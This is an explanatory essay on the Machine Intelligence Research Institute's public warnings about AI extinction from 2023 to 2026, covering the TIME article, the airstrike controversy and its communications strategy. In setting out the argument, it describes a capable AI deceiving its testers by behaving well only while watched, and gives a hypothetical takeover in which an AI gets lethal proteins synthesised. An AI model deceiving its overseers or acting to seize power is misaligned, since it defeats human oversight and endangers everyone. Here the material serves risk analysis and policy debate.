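# MIRI's blunt public warnings of extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

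## What MIRI is and why it turned from research to public warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. For most of its history it did technical research and addressed other researchers. In 2023 it began telling the public and governments bluntly that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at every mental task, would kill everyone and that they must stop its development. MIRI means "everyone" literally. Its subject is extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans, as distinct from lesser catastrophes. Its central request is a halt, meaning a government-enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence.

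Three people have shaped this strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute and has chaired its board since 2023. Nate Soares was executive director until that year and then became president. Malo Bourgon, the longtime chief operating officer, took over as chief executive. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him in 2026 as the institute's leader.

### Technical work, 2000 to 2020

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to its mission and strategy update (MIRI 2024), the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the opposite of MIRI's present aim, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong. Around 2003 the group turned to the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, which he then called the Friendly AI problem and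 researchers now call alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to human survival. In 2013 it dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and concentrated on research.

The programme MIRI took up then, agent foundations, is the abstract study of what it means for a system to pursue goals, reason about a world that contains it, and trust a successor. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, studied when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) explained to a reader that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose actions one cannot predict in detail. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlights two other pieces of theory. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the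 usual assumption that an agent has a fixed channel for inputs and outputs, and let the line between agent and environment depend on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the true one.

From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a more engineering-heavy programme, most of which it kept secret. Soares described the aim as new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the procedure behind modern machine learning that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In December 2020 MIRI published his verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the field or the underlying theory, but he thought the work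 was moving too slowly for the time that remained. MIRI began to scale back its research, and some of the staff left.

MIRI's leaders also remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals from the rest of the field, so they had no obvious rival programme to join.

### The argument for expecting extinction

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) set out the argument at length for readers who already knew the field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) introduces the argument to newcomers. The argument has five steps.

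MIRI's warning begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its output scores well, instead of writing its rules themselves as they would for an ordinary program. Nobody can tell from those values why the AI does what it does. Yudkowsky, in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, called the results "giant, inscrutable matrices".

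MIRI concludes that developers cannot specify what such a system will pursue. It argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, and that companies are trying to produce it because it is useful. Such behaviour need not involve desires or feelings. Training selects for good behaviour only in the situations it includes, and these have to be safe, since nobody can let an AI kill its operators and then correct it. The good behaviour must therefore carry over to dangerous conditions, which differ from anything in the training, and *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to doubt that it will. One is that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well only to deceive the people testing it, a problem that weaker systems might never display.

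Meanwhile, AI capability keeps rising and has no natural limit at the human level. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from human games. A cautious developer who stops at a weak, harmless system changes little, because others will build the stronger one.

A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human survival would then defeat humanity. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and pays an unwitting person to mix the resulting proteins, to obtain microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, so a flaw in the biology would not refute the argument. MIRI holds that the goals would conflict because most goals a superintelligence could have, and most states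 of the world it could bring about, would be incompatible with human life.

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that people won't get a second try at alignment. Science usually advances through failures, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, and that with a textbook from a century in the future they might need six months. He also doesn't require perfection, and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people.

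People in the field often summarize their view as a p(doom), their stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number means little without its time span and conditions. MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%", but only if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. That condition makes the figure an argument for acting as well as a forecast.

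In the comments under a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), one critic observed that Yudkowsky had formed the argument when he expected a quite different technology to produce AGI, and that it hardly changed after neural networks took over. Today's systems learn from human writing, the critic said, and might pick up human values along with it. Another objected that "hard to make safe" does not imply "kills everyone", since an AI might win and still strike a bargain with people, or might have no aims of its own and work as a tool. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own understanding, replied that the argument had never depended mainly on the underlying technology. He said it depends on how powerful a system is and how precisely anyone can fix its goals, and that training makes goals harder to fix precisely than hand-written code would. He compared the situation to chess against a far stronger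 program, where a person can predict who will lose without predicting the moves. The comparison supports the claim about who would win a conflict, but it does not help decide whether a system trained on human writing would end up in one. For that question, Sabien referred readers to the supplements to MIRI's 2025 book.

### The essays of 2022

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up its bleak views. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, "Death with Dignity", on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place. The date and the mock announcement in its title were a joke, but he meant the pessimism seriously. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, summarises the essay as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, since nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work, and that the right thing to do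 is to maximise the log odds of survival, in a frame of mind Yudkowsky called dying with dignity.

If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, so the two improvements count about the same on this scale. Small gains are therefore worth working for even in a nearly hopeless position, and the slogan was not advice to give up. The reply's author did not dispute that aim, but found the slogan depressing and doubted that people who adopted it would work better.

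Two months later, in June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. It argued that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, and that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Restraint by the big companies would only buy time, it said, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Yudkowsky mentioned the worldwide stop only in passing, as an exception, but by the following spring he was asking for something close to it in an article for TIME magazine.

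### Why despair led to a campaign

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. The models behind it were better than some MIRI staff had expected, which made it more plausible to them that AI capable of destroying the world would need few or no new ideas. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away.

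The political news was better. Neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI concluded that the Overton window (the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme) had shifted.

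MIRI had reasons for its earlier silence. Gretta Duleba, whom it hired in 2023 to run communications, listed some of them in the comments under the post in which MIRI (2023) announced its new leadership. MIRI had long worried that talking about how powerful AI could become would only make others build it faster. Staff had also expected outsiders to dismiss or misunderstand them, or had not wanted to frighten people. But Duleba wrote, "I think it's time to freak them out." Months of media appearances and polling had shown that the public was far more receptive than people in the technology industry, whose reactions MIRI had used as its guide.

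This was evidence that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would act. Bourgon wrote in the strategy update that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to do so. MIRI turned from research to campaigning because its hope in a technical solution had fallen below its hope in governments, which had risen a little from almost nothing. Bourgon added that early work on policy might help later if an AI disaster short of extinction alarmed politicians.

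The change of leadership was part of the turn to public warning. Bourgon began running the institute on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially took over in June. Soares wrote that morale had been low for years and that he had seen few hopeful paths until wider awareness of AI opened "new social and political possibilities". He thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update ranked policy first among its objectives, followed by communications, mainly to support policy, and then research. The policy objective was to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands it far better and can keep it out of reckless hands. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. MIRI was not asking for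 a permanent ban, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

Bourgon also called candid and honest communication a good default. Candour, in this debate, means saying plainly what danger one believes in and what remedy one thinks necessary. A candid speaker can still be polite. Moderation means choosing milder claims or smaller requests than one's beliefs imply, in order to stay credible or build coalitions. Someone who believes the risk is 5% and asks for safety tests is reporting a different belief, not moderating. Incrementalists take AI risk seriously but favour stepwise measures such as reporting rules, testing and safety research. They may be moderating or stating what they actually believe, and outsiders often cannot tell which. MIRI could be candid and still be mistaken about extinction, or be right and fail to persuade anyone.

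### What the turn cost inside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, hired in 2023 to manage MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had more to offer through research. She saw a lack of technical, preferably empirical, arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from persuading them than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

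The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both. Demski said more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for over a month, and the decision process and then the search for work and grants had taken up much of his research time that year. He also felt burned out after years of secrecy. He thought secret research went slowly because it lacked outside feedback, and it had never been clear to him what would happen if the team did find something good.

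Readers of the newsletter saw a contradiction. One wrote that a pause is useful because it gives time to solve the problem, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting people who work on it. Someone on MIRI's side replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope in the kind it had stopped supporting. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds. On that view, the purpose of a halt need not be to give today's researchers more time.

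MIRI's funding was also uncertain. It expected to have $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years (MIRI 2024), but it did not know how many of the donors who had paid for research would pay for a campaign. The new message also put MIRI's reputation at risk in a way the old work had not. One commenter on the strategy update warned that if MIRI told the world alignment was hard, and the next few years brought progress or something most people could not distinguish from it, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings about AI.

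## The 2023 TIME article and its call to shut AI development down

On 29 March 2023 TIME magazine published an article by Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He warned general readers, as he had already warned specialists in *AGI Ruin*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He asked governments for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems, and said they should be ready to enforce it by bombing data centres. MIRI counts the article as the start of its new public outreach.

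### The pause letter

On the same day, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

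Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He respected the people who had, and thought such a pause would be better than none, but he believed the letter understated the danger and proposed too little. It referred to "human-competitive" intelligence, while he was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He thought nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, and that a lab might cross one without noticing.

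They also disagreed about how much time was needed. Getting from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill everybody. He would have backed a six-month moratorium if anyone had a survival plan that needed only six months, but he knew of none.

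A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the TIME article asked whether a weaker step that the world will take is better than a stronger one it never takes, and whether the weaker step might make the next one easier. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in the article. He wrote that people who had just heard of the danger and reacted sensibly deserved to learn how bad things were, instead of being told that a six-month pause would fix them. On this view, making a small request misleads people about the size of the problem. But he could have both signed the letter and published the article, so his refusal makes sense only if his signature would have misled people more than the article could correct.

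### What the article told its readers

Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like present conditions, is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this the obvious outcome, not a remote possibility. He allowed that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but said this would require careful preparation, new scientific insights, and probably AI whose workings are less opaque than those of today's systems.

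Yudkowsky wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues", including himself, expected extinction. Futurism noted that he cited an expert survey in which a number of respondents were deeply concerned about existential risks from AI. Deep concern is much weaker than expecting everyone to die, and a reader new to the subject could easily have concluded that researchers agreed with him more than they did.

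Yudkowsky compared people fighting a superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He wrote that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and that just hearing this should make a sensible person panic. He said DeepMind had no plan at all.

Yudkowsky also explained why he was appealing to people outside the industry. Many researchers expected a catastrophe, he wrote, and more of them admitted it in private than in public. He said they kept working because each believed that others would carry on even if they themselves quit. He asked the rest of humanity to step in and solve this collective action problem.

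Yudkowsky proposed a ban under which governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and stop all large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the limit over the years, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing. They would also track every GPU sold. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. If the United States went first, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

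On enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. MIRI later developed the idea of an enforced halt into a draft treaty.

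### Why he stated the price

Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause extinction, they often said that perhaps nobody should build it. He had spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, and he found this reaction refreshingly sane. He thought these people deserved an honest account of what stopping AI development would take.

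He also had a political reason, arguing that policymakers would agree to so large a request only if they understood that business as usual would kill their own children. He wrote about his own family for the same reason, quoting an email from his partner about her daughter, Nina, who had lost a tooth on the day her mother saw GPT-4's results on standardized tests. He wrote that when insiders talk to each other about the grief of watching a daughter lose a tooth and expecting that she won't grow up, the time for "political chess" about a six-month moratorium has passed.

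Yudkowsky gave a further reason the day after publication, in Twitter notes that the LessWrong copy reproduces. He said he had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it, because a writer who hides the force behind a policy can win support without having to justify that force. By stating how much force his policy would require, he said, he was helping honest opponents argue that it was too much.

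Most of this defends the article's honesty. Only the point about policymakers is about whether bluntness works, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to work. On 31 March he wrote that he did not think governments would adopt his proposal, and that he expected everyone to die. A later reviewer on LessWrong called the TIME article an important milestone in MIRI's strategy. The reviewer recalled that Yudkowsky had once told people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to first try the easier task of banning gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. Yudkowsky replied that he was still no great optimist about policy, but that "there is just nothing else left."

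### From TIME to the White House

Within days, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the article at a White House briefing. He told Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, that an expert from MIRI was predicting that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development was paused indefinitely. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* reported that the reporters laughed. The press secretary laughed too, according to Asher (2023) in the Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*. Both outlets put the laughter in their headlines, ahead of anything she said about policy.

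Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter in 2024, described the episode there as "concerned questioning". That is generous, since the exchange made the room laugh, and it doesn't show that anyone in the administration had become worried. Still, Doocy repeated Yudkowsky's central claim almost word for word at the White House a few days after it appeared in TIME, along with the request for an indefinite pause.

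Stewart also wrote that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. This is MIRI's own claim, and he gave no figures. If it is right, the article reached far more people than MIRI's research papers or LessWrong essays could have.

A TED talk followed the article. Coffey's *AI Endgame* describes it as a talk of about ten minutes titled "Will Superintelligent AI End the World?" Stewart thought the talk and the article both had a big impact. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeared on a number of podcasts. MIRI thought the best of these on substance was Yudkowsky's conversation with the interviewer Logan Bartlett, which lasted several hours.

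In December 2023 Bourgon took part in a Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Senators Schumer and Heinrich, both Democrats, and Young and Rounds, both Republicans, had invited him and fifteen others. Bourgon submitted a written statement, which Stewart recommended a few months later as the best current account of what MIRI wanted from governments.

It is hard to say how much of this MIRI owed to the article. The question at the White House plainly came from it. But the invitation to the Senate came more than eight months later, and MIRI credited developments such as the release of ChatGPT with shifting the Overton window. The invitation does suggest that the airstrike sentence had not made MIRI unwelcome in the Senate.

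### The dispute over the airstrike sentence

The passage on enforcement soon drew attention away from the rest of the article. Vice's headline was "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. On Twitter, some critics quoted the article as a call for violence, and others took it to recommend nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join the ban.

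Vice's headline was harsh but close to what Yudkowsky had written. He had ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war, and he expected advanced AI to cause extinction. The claim that he had called for nuclear strikes was wrong, and he corrected it on 31 March. He meant that governments should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

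He also argued that countries should announce well in advance what would make them use force, because he blamed both world wars on countries not making this clear. If Russia thought its nuclear threats would protect a data centre, and the allies intended to bomb it anyway, the misunderstanding could start a nuclear war. By this reasoning, the allies should state their intentions even if they are wrong about the danger of AI.

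Yudkowsky replied to the charge of violence by arguing that every law and every effective treaty depends on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He distinguished this lawful force from what people ordinarily mean by violence, since people who say they oppose violence do not usually mean that the state should abolish taxation. He described calling his proposal violence as hysteria and warned that it might encourage actual terrorism.

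This reply works for a treaty that countries enforce against its members. But the disputed sentence was about a country that had not signed the agreement. Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the TIME article thought Israel had been right to strike, but objected that international law had not permitted it and no treaty had authorised it. The commenter knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-signatory unless the non-signatory attacks a member first.

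The Osirak strike therefore shows that a state can destroy an unfinished facility it fears, but not that such a strike counts as lawful force, as Yudkowsky's distinction requires. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the precedent is weak evidence about the riskier case he had in mind.

Another critic, writing on LessWrong, rejected the distinction altogether, saying that a killing by the police is violent even when it is legal and morally right. But the critic sympathised with Yudkowsky for speaking plainly, because anyone who wants such a treaty to work must accept force if diplomacy fails. Without enforcement, the critic argued, the most ethical developers would stop and the others would continue. The critic did not want anyone to bomb data centres, and had declined to sign any of the letters for that reason. Yudkowsky had said he wanted to make this kind of argument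 possible, and here an opponent had understood what his proposal required and rejected it.

Much of the disagreement is about probability. Suppose that leaving a data centre alone leads to extinction with probability *q*, that bombing it leads to nuclear war with probability *r*, and that extinction would be *k* times as bad as nuclear war. Ignoring all other consequences, the strike is worth the risk only if *q* × *k* is greater than *r*. Yudkowsky thinks *q* is very high for a data centre that is about to produce a superhuman AI, so he can accept a large *r*. Someone who puts *q* at one in a thousand would have to think extinction more than a hundred times as bad as nuclear war to accept a 10% risk of nuclear war. That person could believe Yudkowsky was honest and still completely reject his proposal.

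A LessWrong commenter did a similar calculation about whether to build AI at all. If a safe flight gains 10 points and dying in a crash loses 1,000, a passenger should board only if the chance of survival is at least 99%. With the same values for AI, developers should hold back unless the risk of extinction is below about 1%. This argument for slowing down does not require Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, but it leaves out the harm of stopping somebody who refuses to slow down.

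In October 2023, a reader commenting on MIRI's announcement of its new leadership asked whether the airstrike sentence had been a mistake. The reader thought it important to be clear about what governments would have to do, but suspected that another wording could have been just as clear and harder to misread or attack. Duleba, who by then ran MIRI's communications, agreed, writing "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake." She said MIRI had not anticipated how people would receive the sentence, and would probably have reworked it to make the meaning clearer if it had. She had helped edit the draft before MIRI hired her, and accepted as much of the blame as anyone.

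Her answer fits poorly with Yudkowsky's claim in March that the meaning was plain to any reader who hadn't been misled. In the article he went straight from discovering a GPU cluster to an airstrike, without mentioning warnings or sanctions. He also didn't say that the strike would be conventional, or who would start the nuclear exchange. He clarified both of these points on Twitter, where many of TIME's readers would never see them. MIRI had reached a large audience but had partly lost control of what that audience heard, and it could have avoided some of that loss.

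Better wording could have prevented the false claim about nuclear strikes, but people who understood the proposal and were appalled by it would still have objected. Duleba conceded that the phrasing was flawed but did not withdraw the proposal.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Two months later, in May 2023, the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the kind of priority it gives to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement won the support of people who would probably not have signed Yudkowsky's article. Its hundreds of signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and Chris Anderson, the head of TED.

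| Text | The danger | The request | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Human-competitive" AI | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 1,125 signatories in Business Insider's count |
| TIME article, March 2023 | Superhuman AI will most likely kill everyone | Ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with airstrikes as a means of enforcement | Yudkowsky, as its author |
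| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction, of unstated size | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Hundreds of signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

People could sign the statement whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 90%, and they did not have to agree on when it might come or what governments should do about it. This is probably why so many signed, although the Center for AI Safety does not report their reasons. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to show them how many experts shared that concern.

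The number of signatures on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement cannot settle whether Yudkowsky should have written more mildly, because the Center wrote it for other people to sign, while he wrote his article to state his own view. Both texts name extinction plainly, but the scientists, executives and member of Congress who signed the statement were not asked to endorse a ban, let alone airstrikes. Yudkowsky lost control of his message because of his reference to airstrikes.

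The statement did not call for a halt, so it left out what matters most to someone who believes that only a halt can prevent extinction. It also contained no specific proposal for legislators to vote on. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign it and keep building more powerful systems, as they did.

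## The 2024 communications strategy and its case for candour

On 29 May 2024 MIRI posted its *2024 Communications Strategy*, in which Gretta Duleba explained how MIRI meant to win support for a halt and why it would keep speaking bluntly. In her first year at MIRI, several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window, build up credibility and avoid losing any by being weird. She thought they meant well but rejected their advice.

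### What MIRI asked for

MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. As in the TIME article, governments and militaries would not be exempt. Duleba did not expect ordinary politics to produce such a shutdown. Legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, and she feared they would compromise on any law meant to keep humanity alive until it was ineffective. Like Yudkowsky in TIME, she thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that their own children would otherwise die. She wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

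In the meantime, MIRI repeated its request for an off-switch, which Duleba addressed to AI companies as well as governments. She wanted them to set up international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI project, and procedures for using those controls quickly. A government could agree to this without believing it would ever need to halt anything.

A United Nations advisory body on AI apparently backed off-switches without sharing MIRI's reason for them. In a comment on MIRI's LessWrong post of the strategy, a reader who had just returned from a meeting of the body reported that its interim report called for off-switches, although the rest of the report assumed that AI would not be a big deal any time soon.

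Other readers doubted that an off-switch would be enough. One argued that banning only training runs larger than the current record would give humanity less than twice as much time, because AI improves at least as much through better algorithms, which researchers find mostly with small test runs, as through larger training runs. Another worried more about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. No government can switch off a model on a private computer, and this reader expected criminals, terrorists or reckless hobbyists to cause the first obvious disasters with them.

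Duleba replied that the point about algorithms made real understanding among powerful people even more important, because they could then adapt the rules as conditions changed. She thought even a little extra time might help if people used it to enhance human minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares favoured. She also called MIRI's policy proposals "an incredible longshot". A reader objected that MIRI should have said so in the strategy, since a long shot looks very different from a plan its authors expect to work. Duleba called this reasonable and pointed out that MIRI had been clear about the odds in January.

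### Whom MIRI wanted to reach, and how

MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. Some lacked the background to check MIRI's claims, so it also needed to reach their advisers. Duleba was most hopeful about advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with experience in national security. She did not expect MIRI to convince a large majority of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think it had to. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to technical readers, who were its most committed supporters and, Duleba thought, the only people who could hold its arguments to a high standard.

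Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content, her own terms. Rock content, such as a website or a book, stays useful for years. Wave content, such as a talk show appearance or a social media post, follows the news and is soon forgotten. She imagined somebody who first hears of MIRI on a talk show, then looks up its website or book, and finally follows it on social media, where they keep seeing reminders. MIRI had work to do at almost every step, and she decided to begin with the rock content. The team was considering a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

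At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and one colleague. When readers asked what it had produced that year, she could point mainly to a monthly newsletter. The team was turning down most press requests. One reader worried that national security officials would never see MIRI's material, however excellent, and asked how MIRI would get their attention. Duleba said it was looking for test readers from the right groups and would leave most of the delivery to others, but she would not go into detail. She also declined to announce targets with dates. She hoped to hear from people in policy conversations that MIRI's materials had been useful, which is a sensible test, though outsiders cannot check it.

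The team decided not to organise protests or other grass-roots campaigns, though some staff joined protests as individuals. It also left demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities to other groups. Duleba thought nobody could safely demonstrate the capabilities that worried MIRI most, because by the time anyone could, it would be too late. MIRI therefore had to persuade by argument alone, which made it more important that people trusted it.

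MIRI already wanted more of Yudkowsky's time and energy than he had, so it was not trying to make him more famous, and Duleba hoped to find another spokesperson. When a reader later asked whether this was still the plan, MIRI replied that Soares had taken on the role and was giving far more interviews than Yudkowsky during the tour for their 2025 book.

### Few others were speaking plainly

Duleba gave three reasons for bluntness, each of which depends on different assumptions. The first was that MIRI could add more by being candid, since hardly anyone else was. Many other organisations, she wrote, already took the pragmatic route of building coalitions and trading concessions, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version of their views.

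This assumes that the staff of those organisations share MIRI's beliefs. Somebody can agree in private that AI might kill everyone without thinking that it almost certainly will, or that only a halt can prevent it. If that is what Duleba had heard, their milder public statements were candid too. Anonymous surveys of the staff, compared with what their employers publish, could settle this, but she cited none. One reader of the strategy shared her impression and thought that people in AI policy put too much effort into saying things that win them favour. The reader felt that many US policymakers had heard that they should fear AI because of bioweapons but had never heard a clear argument about AI escaping human control.

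Duleba's reasoning also assumes that a candid group does not harm moderate ones. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), describes research on the radical flank effect. Loud activists can help moderates by making their requests look reasonable in comparison, but only if people see the two groups as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that this would hold in AI safety, where the same funders are likely to support both. One could test Duleba's assumption by asking officials whether hearing from MIRI made them more or less willing to listen to groups with smaller requests.

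The gap Duleba wanted to fill has also narrowed. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that 112 British lawmakers have backed a campaign by his group, ControlAI, which also speaks openly of extinction. MIRI would welcome this, but its candour alone now adds less.

### Do audiences see through political speech?

Duleba also argued that audiences are numb to politics as usual and know when someone is manipulating them. According to Duleba, MIRI had given up the "kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a staged pretence, and came across as what it was. When a reader asked why this should work better than the caution that experts recommend, MIRI replied that people automatically discount speech they recognise as political, and that it hoped to avoid this by speaking differently.

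The reader pointed out that the experts presumably know this too, and still advise caution. Bluntness can also lead people to ignore the speaker, turn against the cause or divide over it politically. Duleba is right only if audiences discount a calculated message more than an alarming one. A listener may believe she is sincere and still think she is badly mistaken.

Sincerity alone does not distinguish MIRI from groups that nobody should believe. A hostile commenter wrote that every movement, lunatics included, thinks people just need to "get it", and that doomsday cults are common and earn ridicule. Another commenter defended MIRI by arguing that much of its message is intuitive, because few people would feel safe if a more capable alien species arrived. The critic replied that much of humanity believes it is in regular contact with a benevolent superhuman intelligence, God.

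Researchers could test Duleba's claim by having the same speaker give a blunt version of a message to one audience and a mild version to a similar audience, then measuring trust and agreement separately. If bluntness raised trust but not agreement, her claim about manipulation would hold, but MIRI would be no closer to the halt in AI development it wants.

### Why the size of the request matters

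Duleba's remaining reason, which she thought was probably the most important, was that MIRI was asking for a very large measure and only the full message could move people to take it. Soares later argued much the same in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, writing that a bill asking for annual reports gives politicians little reason to think its backers expect everyone to die.

Governments seem unlikely to shut down a valuable industry over a danger that nobody has described to them. But even if a halt requires stating the full message, doing so may not be enough to bring one about. People might also support a halt for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs. Duleba's argument favours candour only if a halt is worth much more than anything a moderate campaign could achieve.

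The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the choice depends on the goal. Suppose that a candid campaign and a moderate one have these chances:

| Result | Candid campaign | Moderate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A halt | 4% | 1% |
| Partial rules only | 16% | 50% |
| Neither | 80% | 49% |

If a halt lowers the risk of extinction by *h* percentage points and partial rules lower it by *r* points, the candid campaign lowers the risk by 0.04*h* + 0.16*r* points on average, and the moderate one by 0.01*h* + 0.50*r*. The candid campaign does better if 0.03*h* is greater than 0.34*r*, which requires *r* to be less than about 9% of *h*.

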